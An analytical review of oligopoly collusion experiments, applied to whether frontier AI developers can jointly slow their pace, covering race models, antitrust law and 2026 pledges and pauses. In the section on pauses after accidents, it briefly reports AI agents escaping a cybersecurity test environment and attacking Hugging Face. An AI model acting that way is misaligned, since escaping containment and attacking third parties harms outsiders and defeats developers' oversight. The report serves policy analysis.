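Longer games probably also increase the effect of the number of firms on collusion, at least when firms set quantities. In the 1,200-round games of Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), behaviour changed only after about 100 rounds, so a 20-round experiment ends before pairs have learned to collude. By the end, pairs in these games colluded more than trios, and much more than groups of four in a similar experiment by Oechssler and colleagues.

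In the pooled data of Engel's 2015 meta-analysis, by contrast, each extra round lowered the score of pairs by 0.14 points out of 100, with no clear change in larger markets. But this estimate comes from comparing different experiments, and it is no longer significant once Engel allows for similarities between results from the same paper. The long experiments are better evidence because they followed the same participants over time.

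### Payoff tables

Gürerk and Selten (2010), in *The Effect of Payoff Tables on Experimental Oligopoly Behavior*, gave half of their 180 students a printed table of the profit from every combination of their own output and their rivals' total output, and gave the other half only the formula. Groups of two, three or four played for 100 rounds in a Cournot market with no costs, where the price was 60 minus total output. For each group size, there were ten markets with the table and ten without.

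Gürerk and Selten expected that a table might make the collusive output easier to find, but also the best reply. The table mostly helped collusion. In the first five rounds, 49% of choices were closest to the collusive output with the table, compared with 29% without it. Fewer than 10% of choices were exact best replies in either condition, although participants with the table could have looked them up.

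In the next table, a market counts as collusive if its average output in rounds 61 to 90 was closer to the collusive level than to the Nash or competitive level.

| Firms | Collusive markets without a table | Collusive markets with a table | Fall in average output with a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6% |
| 3 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10% |

Pairs learned to collude without a payoff table, while the table helped trios collude throughout. The table therefore seems to narrow the gap between two firms and three. But the evidence is thin, because even if the table made no difference, there would be a 31% chance that at least four of the six collusive trios were in the group that had it.

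Firms also colluded in three of the 20 four-firm markets, which is more than the 2004 experiment by Huck and colleagues would suggest. Participants here had four times as many rounds and saw each rival's output and profit. Four firms can evidently collude without talking in a simple enough market, but they do so much less often than two.

A profit calculator may affect behavior in the same way as a profit table. Gürerk and Selten cite an experiment by Requate and Waichman in which pairs of firms behaved alike with either one. Whether this holds for three or four firms is an open question.

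### Continuous time

Firms can usually change their prices at any moment, but most experiments make everyone choose simultaneously in rounds. Horstmann compared the two set-ups with 240 students, in markets of two and three firms. One version had 60 rounds, and the other ran continuously for about 30 minutes, with profits updated five times a second.

He expected more collusion in continuous time, because a firm can respond to a price cut immediately. He found less, with a one-sided p-value of 0.038. Because the difference went against his prediction, a two-sided test is more appropriate, and it gives a p-value of about 0.08. He also ran all the sessions with rounds before any of the continuous ones, so the two sets of participants may have differed.

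The scores below, measured from Nash, leave out the beginning and end of each game.

| Market | 2 firms | 3 firms | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, in rounds | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Prices, continuous | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Quantities, in rounds | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Quantities, continuous | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When firms set prices, the number of firms had the same effect on collusion in continuous time as in rounds. When firms set quantities, the effect was twice as large in continuous time, but markets of the same kind varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference, which has a standard error of about 0.28. Martinez-Martinez and Normann also found an effect in continuous time, so it does not depend on making people choose in rounds.

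### What sellers see and how much they earn

Information about individual rivals probably widens the gap in collusion between pairs and larger groups, though none of the experiments discussed here shows the whole pattern. In the Berlin markets, groups of four became more competitive when firms could see who earned the most, because they copied that firm. Pairs can use the same information to notice that a rival has cut output and then cut their own. Engel's pooled results suggest that sellers with very little feedback collude about 10 points less on average, but this difference is also no longer statistically significant when he accounts for similarities among results from the same paper.

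The effect of adjusting pay is harder to predict. In the worked example, equalising Nash earnings means multiplying the payoffs of a four-firm market by 2.8. The gain from colluding then rises from 221 to 612 a round, compared with 136 in a two-firm market. The gain from cheating rises from 345 to 957, compared with 153. The ratio between the two gains, and therefore the Friedman index, does not change. If participants respond to the absolute amounts, higher stakes should make them more careful and reduce overproduction in larger markets, which would narrow the number effect.

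Some experimenters go further and keep the payoffs of all the main outcomes fixed as groups grow. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found that the number of firms then no longer affected average output, but Martinez-Martinez and Normann found that cooperation still fell in larger groups.

Engel reports that people in one of his experiments cooperated significantly less when the instructions told them they were competing in a market. Prisoner's dilemma experiments with neutrally worded instructions may therefore overstate how much firms would cooperate.

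### Students, stakes and organisations

A common objection is that students are not managers. In Engel's data, managers scored 21 points higher than students, although this estimate is imprecise. Horstmann notes that most studies comparing the two found similar behaviour. Another objection is that organisations make decisions differently from individuals. Engel found that sellers who had to decide as a group scored 21 points lower than individuals, and this result holds when he allows for similarities within papers.

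The two estimates nearly cancel out, but we can't infer from them how a committee of managers would behave. They also concern the general level of collusion, which experiments can get wrong while still correctly showing that four firms collude less than two do.

The stakes in laboratory markets are small. Gürerk and Selten's participants earned about €18 for two and a half hours. Engel argues that results from related games have usually survived when experimenters raised the stakes, and cites a fairness experiment run in Russia. This is weak support, since sharing money fairly with someone is different from resisting the temptation to undercut them.

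Real firms also don't know their demand exactly. Georgantzís concluded from his review that people who learn by trial and error still tend to behave as simple models with identical firms predict, but depart from the predictions in more complex or unequal markets. In Engel's data, sellers who knew little about the market beforehand colluded about 14 points less, though this estimate is also imprecise. If uncertainty about demand mostly reduces collusion between pairs of firms, which collude more to begin with, the number of firms would matter less in real industries.

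In most experiments no new firm can enter, however high the price. The results are therefore most relevant to industries that are hard to enter, which are also the ones where competition authorities worry about tacit collusion. Engel's data don't provide a useful test of how entry affects collusion. Markets that allowed entry scored 21 points higher on collusion, even though new firms should make it harder, but those experiments were probably unusual in other ways.

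Nearly all experiments use a computer program as the buyer. Collusion was 22 points lower when people played the buyers, so real buyers who can bargain or wait probably limit collusion too.

Laboratory markets have no antitrust law, but tacit collusion is generally legal, so real firms that collude without talking don't face fines either. The missing law matters more in experiments that let participants talk, because real firms that talked as openly would risk prosecution.

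Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, raise the objection that laboratory results may instead understate how often three or four real firms collude tacitly. Executives in the same industry may know and trust one another after many years, and an experiment with strangers can't reproduce that. The 1,200-round games only partly address this objection, because their participants were still strangers.

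### Applying the pooled data to the Airtours merger

In 1999 the tour operator Airtours tried to take over a rival, First Choice. Four large firms sold 79% of short-haul package holidays in their market. The merger would have left three, with shares of 32%, 27% and 20%. The European Commission objected that the remaining firms would collude tacitly, but lost in court in 2002.

The court required proof that firms could see what the others were doing, that they could sustain tacit coordination over time, and that new competitors or customers could not undermine it.

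Engel asked whether laboratory evidence could have helped. No experiment matched the case, which combined differentiated products, capacity booked 18 months ahead and active buyers. Estimating the effect of that exact combination would have required far more than his 657 treatments. He instead compared markets with fewer than four sellers to all larger ones, holding eight other features constant. The markets with fewer sellers scored 20 points higher, with a standard error of about 5. He concluded that the merger would have increased collusion substantially and that the evidence supported the Commission.

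His estimate is probably too high for this merger, since markets with fewer than four sellers include pairs as well as trios. The average scores for each number of sellers, with no other features held constant, are:

| Sellers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 56 | 44 | 30 | 44 | 37 |

The difference between three sellers and four is 14 points. Engel also measures from the competitive outcome, and on that measure Cournot firms that simply play Nash score 50 when there are three of them and 40 when there are four. Because he treated the holiday firms as choosing quantities, up to 10 of the 14 points could appear without any change in tacit collusion, which the Commission's case depended on.

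The average for five sellers is as high as the average for three, which shows how much pooled results depend on which experiments are included. This may also explain why Engel found almost no effect of inequality between firms, although several experiments that compared equal and unequal firms directly found less collusion among unequal firms. His regression for the Airtours case explains only 18% of the variation between treatments.

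The data can therefore support a prediction that a merger will raise prices on average, but they can't predict how much a particular industry will collude. They also don't resolve the dispute over monitoring, retaliation and entry that decided the case. Engel did not think an authority should decide a merger on experimental evidence alone.

### What the European Commission feared

Evidence from real industries is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe tacit collusion directly. Davies, Olczak and Coles studied where the Commission expected to find it, and Davies and Olczak summarise the results. Among more than 2,400 merger decisions from 1990 to 2004, they found 62 in which the Commission seriously discussed tacit collusion. The Commission intervened in 25 of these mergers, which covered 222 markets. It objected to likely tacit collusion in 29 markets and to single-firm dominance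 in 89.

A model using only the combined share of the two largest firms and the ratio between their shares correctly predicted 79% of these decisions. The table shows its predictions for different sizes of the second-largest firm.

| Share of the largest firm | No objection | Objection to tacit collusion | Objection to a single dominant firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Second firm has 18–35% | Second firm has more than 35% | Second firm has less than 18% |
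| 55% | Never | Second firm has more than 37% | Second firm has less than 37% |
| 65% | Never | Never | Always |

The Commission mainly worried about tacit collusion when two firms of similar size dominated a market. Airtours, where it objected to a market with three firms, was unusual. The Commission later became even more cautious. In 13 comparable mergers between 2004 and 2007, it cited tacit collusion in only two of 274 markets, and in both it also expected harm without any coordination.

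This agrees with the laboratory results but only weakly confirms them. The decisions reflect what officials believed would happen, and the mergers they blocked never took place. Officials and experimenters may also have started from the same theory of collusion, in which two similar firms collude most easily.

### Why cartels have more members

Prosecuted cartels look quite different. Davies and Olczak examined 41 cartels that the Commission prosecuted between 1990 and 2006 and found a median of five members, compared with medians of about seven or eight in older collections of cases. Only five of the 41 had the kind of structure that would have made the Commission fear tacit collusion after a merger, and 25 would have raised no concern about dominance. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review of cartel studies, which Davies and Olczak discuss, found no clear relationship between concentration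 and cartels.

A weak link between concentration and cartels need not contradict the laboratory finding that tacit collusion is easier with fewer firms, because firms that already keep prices high without communicating have less need of a cartel. In Fonseca and Normann's price-setting markets, for example, four firms gained more from talking than two did. The industries where tacit collusion is easiest may therefore produce few cartels, so one would expect the link to be weak.

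Selection bias could produce the same pattern, since researchers study only detected cartels. If each member independently had a 10% chance of giving the cartel away, the authorities would discover 19% of two-member cartels but 47% of six-member cartels. If both sizes were equally common, prosecuted cases would include about two and a half times as many six-member cartels as two-member ones.

A median of five members doesn't show that five firms are especially likely to form a cartel, because there may be more industries with five large firms than with two. Some industries may also have many firms because they had a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a cartel's high prices can keep firms in business that competition would have eliminated.

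Price histories could help separate these explanations. Davies and Olczak cite evidence from the economist Joseph Harrington that prices tend to fall before a cartel forms, as they would if firms turned to explicit collusion after tacit collusion had failed. But weaker demand would also lower prices and give firms a reason to form a cartel, even if they had never colluded before.

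## What the experiments imply for restraint among frontier AI developers

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In 2026 many of their employees said the industry might be moving too fast, and in July more than 1,200 signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they did not call for a pause but asked the US government to help develop ways to slow down together, because every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

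In laboratory markets, four sellers who can't talk usually fail to hold a high price that would earn them all more, while two often manage it. By analogy, a few AI developers could all prefer a slower pace and still fail to keep to one. Commentators compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but no study seems to have drawn this inference from market experiments. Economists who model the race, such as Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, build on theories of patent races and contests instead. The inference is therefore an extrapolation, and its strength depends on how closely the race resembles a laboratory market.

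### How many developers there are

Four companies usually count as the leaders: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind) and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which some reports call SpaceXAI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* compares these four as contenders for 2027. Gan assumes three, following a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Meta would be a fifth, and it signed the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls, alongside the four leaders and the chip maker Nvidia.

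Counting firms by computing power would include companies that matter but aren't contenders. Nvidia signed the accord as a supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds, so Google is both Anthropic's rival and one of its distributors. Suppliers know roughly how much computing power each customer buys, so they could help monitor a slowdown.

Whether Chinese developers count as players depends on how long a slowdown lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week slowdown would therefore concern four or five companies. A year-long slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up, and it could hardly last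 unless they joined.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and rivals can then build on them. Gan studies an idealized version of this, in which every lab publishes all its findings immediately. In that case no lab can get ahead, so labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases come late, leave out part of the research, and reach foreign rivals, so they are more likely to add competitors than to slow the race.

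The widest count, from a 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), is 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few could compete for the lead, but several belonged to groups that dismissed safety concerns.

### What extra teams do to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a widely cited model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, *n* teams play the game once. Each has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and a limit μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. If disaster follows, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others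 get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind a rival's victory.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the most capable team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can just beat it by choosing *s* − Δ, which is also the runner-up's expected payoff from doing so. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* measures how much teams dislike a rival's victory. Overtaking gives the runner-up the higher payoff when *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is long enough. When *e* is 1, teams find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and the leader's safety can't exceed its lead. Adding teams shortens the average lead, which is μ/(*n* + 1) with *n* teams.

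Gan's model is closer to the present industry. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's value. The model covers the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that outperforms human experts in every field. In Gan's baseline, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability to 6%.

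The table gives the risk in both models. The figures for the 2016 model follow from the rules above with *e* = 1.

| Teams | 2016 model, risk when skill counts for little (μ = 1) | 2016 model, risk when skill counts for more (μ = 4) | Gan, share of computing power spent on capability | Gan, risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 39% | 95% | 81% |
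| 5 | 83% | 45% | 95% | 81% |
| 6 | 86% | 50% | – | – |

Gan's numbers stop rising at four labs only because the labs have reached the highest research share the model allows. Gan also assumes that total risk at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab adds its own risk, a lab's research share can fall as more labs enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

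Other race models give similar results. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author of one of them, says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that more firms make the race riskier as they try to outpace one another. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives a simpler reason. A larger group is more likely to include at least one team that skips precautions, and that team then wins.

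These results describe what happens when every team plays its best reply, which is the counterpart of the Nash price falling as firms enter a Cournot market. The number effect is separate and would come on top of that. If it carries over, two AI developers might sometimes hold back more than their individual interests dictate, while four or five would not. The models above already predict the fastest race where such restraint is least likely.

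### What a developer gains by breaking ranks

Gan's formulas also show how strong the temptation is. The next table sets a lab's payoff at 100 when all three labs race.

| What the three labs do | Payoff of the lab in question |
|---|---|
| All race | 100 |
| All follow the common rule | 332 |
| It alone slows to the common rule's pace | 79 |
| It alone breaks the common rule | about 570 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but with much more to gain from cooperation than in a typical market experiment. In a Cournot market, collusion raises profits above the Nash level by 12% with two firms and 56% with four, whereas cooperation here more than triples the payoff. Almost all of that gain comes from the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. A developer who thinks the chance is a few percent has far less reason to hold back, so disagreement about the risk matters as much as the number of labs.

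In this model, one lab can reduce the risk by slowing down on its own. If it slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. The rivals earn more than twice as much as they did in the race.

Smaller acts of restraint can backfire. With three labs, rivals near the racing outcome respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is more than 3 times what each lab keeps without winning. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold rises to 8 times with four labs and 15 times with five.

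The value of a lead also determines which experiments are the better guide. If the first developer to arrive takes nearly everything, the race resembles price competition with identical goods, where one defector takes the others' sales and even groups of three fail to collude without communication. If a lead brings only a larger share, the race resembles quantity competition, where six firms that could talk stayed close to the collusive output. Gan's baseline is in between. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, and a lab six weeks behind them still wins 31% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. But Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at an assumed speed, rather than estimating it from market data.

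Legal scholars also disagree on this point. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, disputes the fear that a few companies will monopolise the industry. But a developer whose models can improve their successors might turn a short lead into a long one, and no past market offers a guide to that.

### What rivals can see

Participants in most market experiments see their rivals' choices after every round. AI developers see each other's products but not the training of the next model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to make them even more secretive. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

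In the simplest price-setting market, collusion is harder to sustain when firms are slow to notice cheating. With four firms, collusion can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.75 and everyone sees a price cut at once. If a cut stays hidden for *k* rounds, the threshold rises to the *k*-th root of 0.75, which is 0.91 for three rounds and 0.95 for six. In a race where leads last a few months, a training run hidden for that long could finish before anyone responds.

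Developers have proposed two remedies. OpenAI promised to publish its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a rough common yardstick of capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders can't check figures from OpenAI's internal code. Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in each company with the same access as employees, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

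Better information about rivals could also weaken restraint. In the 2016 race model, risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that knows its lead is small takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. Four-firm Cournot markets in Berlin also became more competitive when participants could see who earned the most. Evidence that a rival is keeping to a pace helps restraint, but this is different from evidence of how far ahead the rival is.

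### Unequal developers and a finish line

In experiments, unequal firms find tacit collusion harder, mainly because no arrangement is obviously fair. AI developers are unequal in money, in their other businesses and in how advanced their models are. An equal delay for everyone would preserve the current ranking, so the leaders have more reason to like it than the firms behind them. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake.

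The objection has already come up between countries. Amodei's September essay called for slowing China's progress as well as pacing the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the state newspaper China Daily, which mocked the plan as a club that wrote its rules before inviting the guests. Laggards may also be the most tempted to cut corners, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests.

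Unlike a market, a race has an end. Sellers expect to compete again next year, but an AI developer that gets far enough ahead may have nothing left to fear from its rivals. Laboratory groups that know when the game will end often collude for most of it and stop in the last few rounds. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale, which developers at full speed cover in about three months. If developers behave like the participants, their restraint would be most fragile near the end of the race, when the danger is greatest.

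### Who pays for restraint

Collusion raises the prices that buyers pay, so economists welcome the number effect, which means that a few competitors are enough to protect buyers. When AI developers slow down, their customers also lose, because they wait longer for better models. But restraint might also protect people who neither own an AI developer nor buy anything from one, and who would be harmed by a catastrophe. The number effect is therefore a concern for anyone who thinks that development is dangerously fast, because it suggests that a few competitors could be enough to prevent restraint.

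Gan's common rule maximises only the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out people who fear a catastrophe, who might want an even slower pace than the labs would choose together, and people waiting for a new medicine, who might want a faster one. Market experiments can't show which group has the better claim, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is.

Having fewer developers would not necessarily make the world safer. In both race models a merger lowers the risk, but it also leaves fewer people in control of a powerful technology. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent this concentration of power. Hanaki and Masiliūnas advise antitrust authorities to worry more about incentives than about the number of firms, and this advice may be more useful here than it was for mergers.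 A rule that makes speed less profitable changes the incentive to race without reducing the number of developers.

### The pessimists' case and the optimists'

Pessimists about restraint can cite nearly all the findings above. There are four or five frontier developers, which in most experiments is too many for tacit collusion. They are unequal and can't see each other's training. They also lack a good way to punish a rival that speeds up, because the obvious response is to speed up too, which increases the danger for everyone, including those who kept their word. Members of Fonseca and Normann's eight-firm cartel were reluctant to punish cheats for much the same reason. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds the real-world case of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

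Optimists about restraint have four arguments. Developers can talk to one another, and talk raised prices steeply in experiments with four firms. They also share a fear of accidents, because a developer that causes a catastrophe is among its victims, whereas a seller that undercuts its rivals suffers only if they respond. Governments can enforce a limit on the pace of development, but no one enforces a laboratory cartel's agreement. Finally, the developers' leaders know one another, unlike participants in a market experiment, and the White House accord commits their companies to meet regularly.

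The finding best supported by the experiments is that talking helps firms cooperate, but the participants talked privately before every round and could check afterwards whether the others had kept their word. AI executives have mostly talked through essays and social media posts, which are closer to the non-binding price announcements that did not help three firms collude in Harrington and colleagues' experiment. The law determines whether developers can communicate more as the participants did.

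In Gan's model, each of *N* labs takes account of only 1/*N* of the danger that its speed adds to the industry. The same fear of accidents therefore deters a lab less in a field of five than in a field of two.

Enforcement by governments was mostly a hope at the end of 2026. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and the accord that he and the companies signed in September has no penalties. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It doesn't limit speed, so Gan predicts that it won't slow the race. Audits could still make each company safer, though in the model, labs use part of any gain in safety to go faster.

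### What competition law lets rivals discuss

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, and judge most others by weighing their harms and benefits (the "rule of reason"). An agreement among rivals to train models more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that plaintiffs could describe it that way, or as an agreement to slow innovation.

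Companies have more freedom to cooperate on safety itself. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways to reduce the danger, and argues that antitrust risk may deter such cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which Holland & Knight call partial protection. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggested in Lawfare in March 2026 that they may have feared closer scrutiny if they had gone further.

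A rough ordering follows, from safest to riskiest:

- A company may decide its own pace and explain the decision in public, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
- Rivals may together ask a government to limit everyone's pace. US courts generally protect joint lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition.
- They may develop safety standards and share safety research, with some legal risk.
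- An agreement on how long to delay training, or on how much computing power to spend, is the most exposed, and no court has yet ruled on one between AI developers.

After Amodei's September essay and his rivals' replies, ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini subscribers in Florida and California sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Google. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing in public to slow down AI development. They say a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They also want AI to slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it among themselves.

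*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on pace. Altman replied that the companies could start without waiting for an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Experiments suggest that uncertainty about what companies may legally discuss can itself hinder coordination. When participants in Andres and colleagues' markets could be fined for what they wrote, they talked more vaguely and colluded less. A law that sets the same limit for everyone avoids this problem, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with each other.

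### Promises that depend on rivals

Several statements from 2026 take the form "we will slow down if others do". In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs before it builds more capable models. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that follows this rule holds back only while it is safely ahead, which is when it has the least to lose by doing so.

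In June Anthropic said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead, writing in Lawfare, noted how unusual it was for a market leader to say publicly that it would stop developing its most lucrative products. According to a Fudan University summary, the company reasoned that pausing alone would achieve much less and leave it behind. A critic in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called Anthropic's statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

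Normann and Sternberg's computer seller followed tit-for-tat, a rule that starts by cooperating. A promise to slow down once everyone else does leaves out that first step. If every developer makes this promise, all of them can keep it without anyone slowing down.

In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's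 September report, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI's promise on evaluators is the clearest case of one developer matching another. It concerns what outsiders can see, which would make later restraint easier to check, but it doesn't slow anyone down. None of the four companies stopped releasing products. By early October Anthropic had released a cheaper model and OpenAI was rolling out a new version of ChatGPT.

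### Pauses after a developer's own accidents

Developers paused some work in 2026, mostly because of their own failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its reinforcement-learning training, in which models learn by trial and error, and slowed other work. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic said in a 31 August post that, after incidents involving its own models, it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

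These pauses show that developers will give up time and money when they think the danger is real. They aren't evidence of tacit collusion, because a developer can pause in its own interest whatever its competitors do, just as a car maker stops a production line after finding a fault. In Gan's terms, an accident raises a lab's estimate of the danger that it bears itself, so its best reply is to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes of pace were a good first step, but asked for predictable and verifiable pacing across the frontier instead of ad hoc decisions.

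### Anthropic's delay and the proposals of November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no specific incident had prompted the delay and the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

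Anthropic's delay is the nearest thing in the record to a seller who raises its price first and hopes that others follow. It doesn't depend on rivals, and it gives them something to match. But they can't easily see it because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company knew the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Its October share prospectus had already listed the delay among the risks to investors. A company has legal reasons not to invent such a disclosure, so the delay is probably real.

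How much a delay hurts a lab is also uncertain. In Gan's baseline, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance of winning against two others by about 2 percentage points. Anthropic also continued smaller research projects, and METR, a nonprofit that had studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

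A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, which calls for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't name anyone to verify compliance or specify consequences for breaking the rules. Amodei wants a law that, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), would let regulators block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, and would make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build its successor.

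In Selten's model of quotas, each of five firms does better by staying out while the other four limit their output, even when agreements are binding. A voluntary standard among AI developers has the same weakness, and its members might also cheat. A US law would cover every American company, but Chinese developers could still stay out, and they would matter more the longer the slowdown lasted. When UA.News compared the two proposals on 3 December, it reported no rival that had matched Anthropic's delay.
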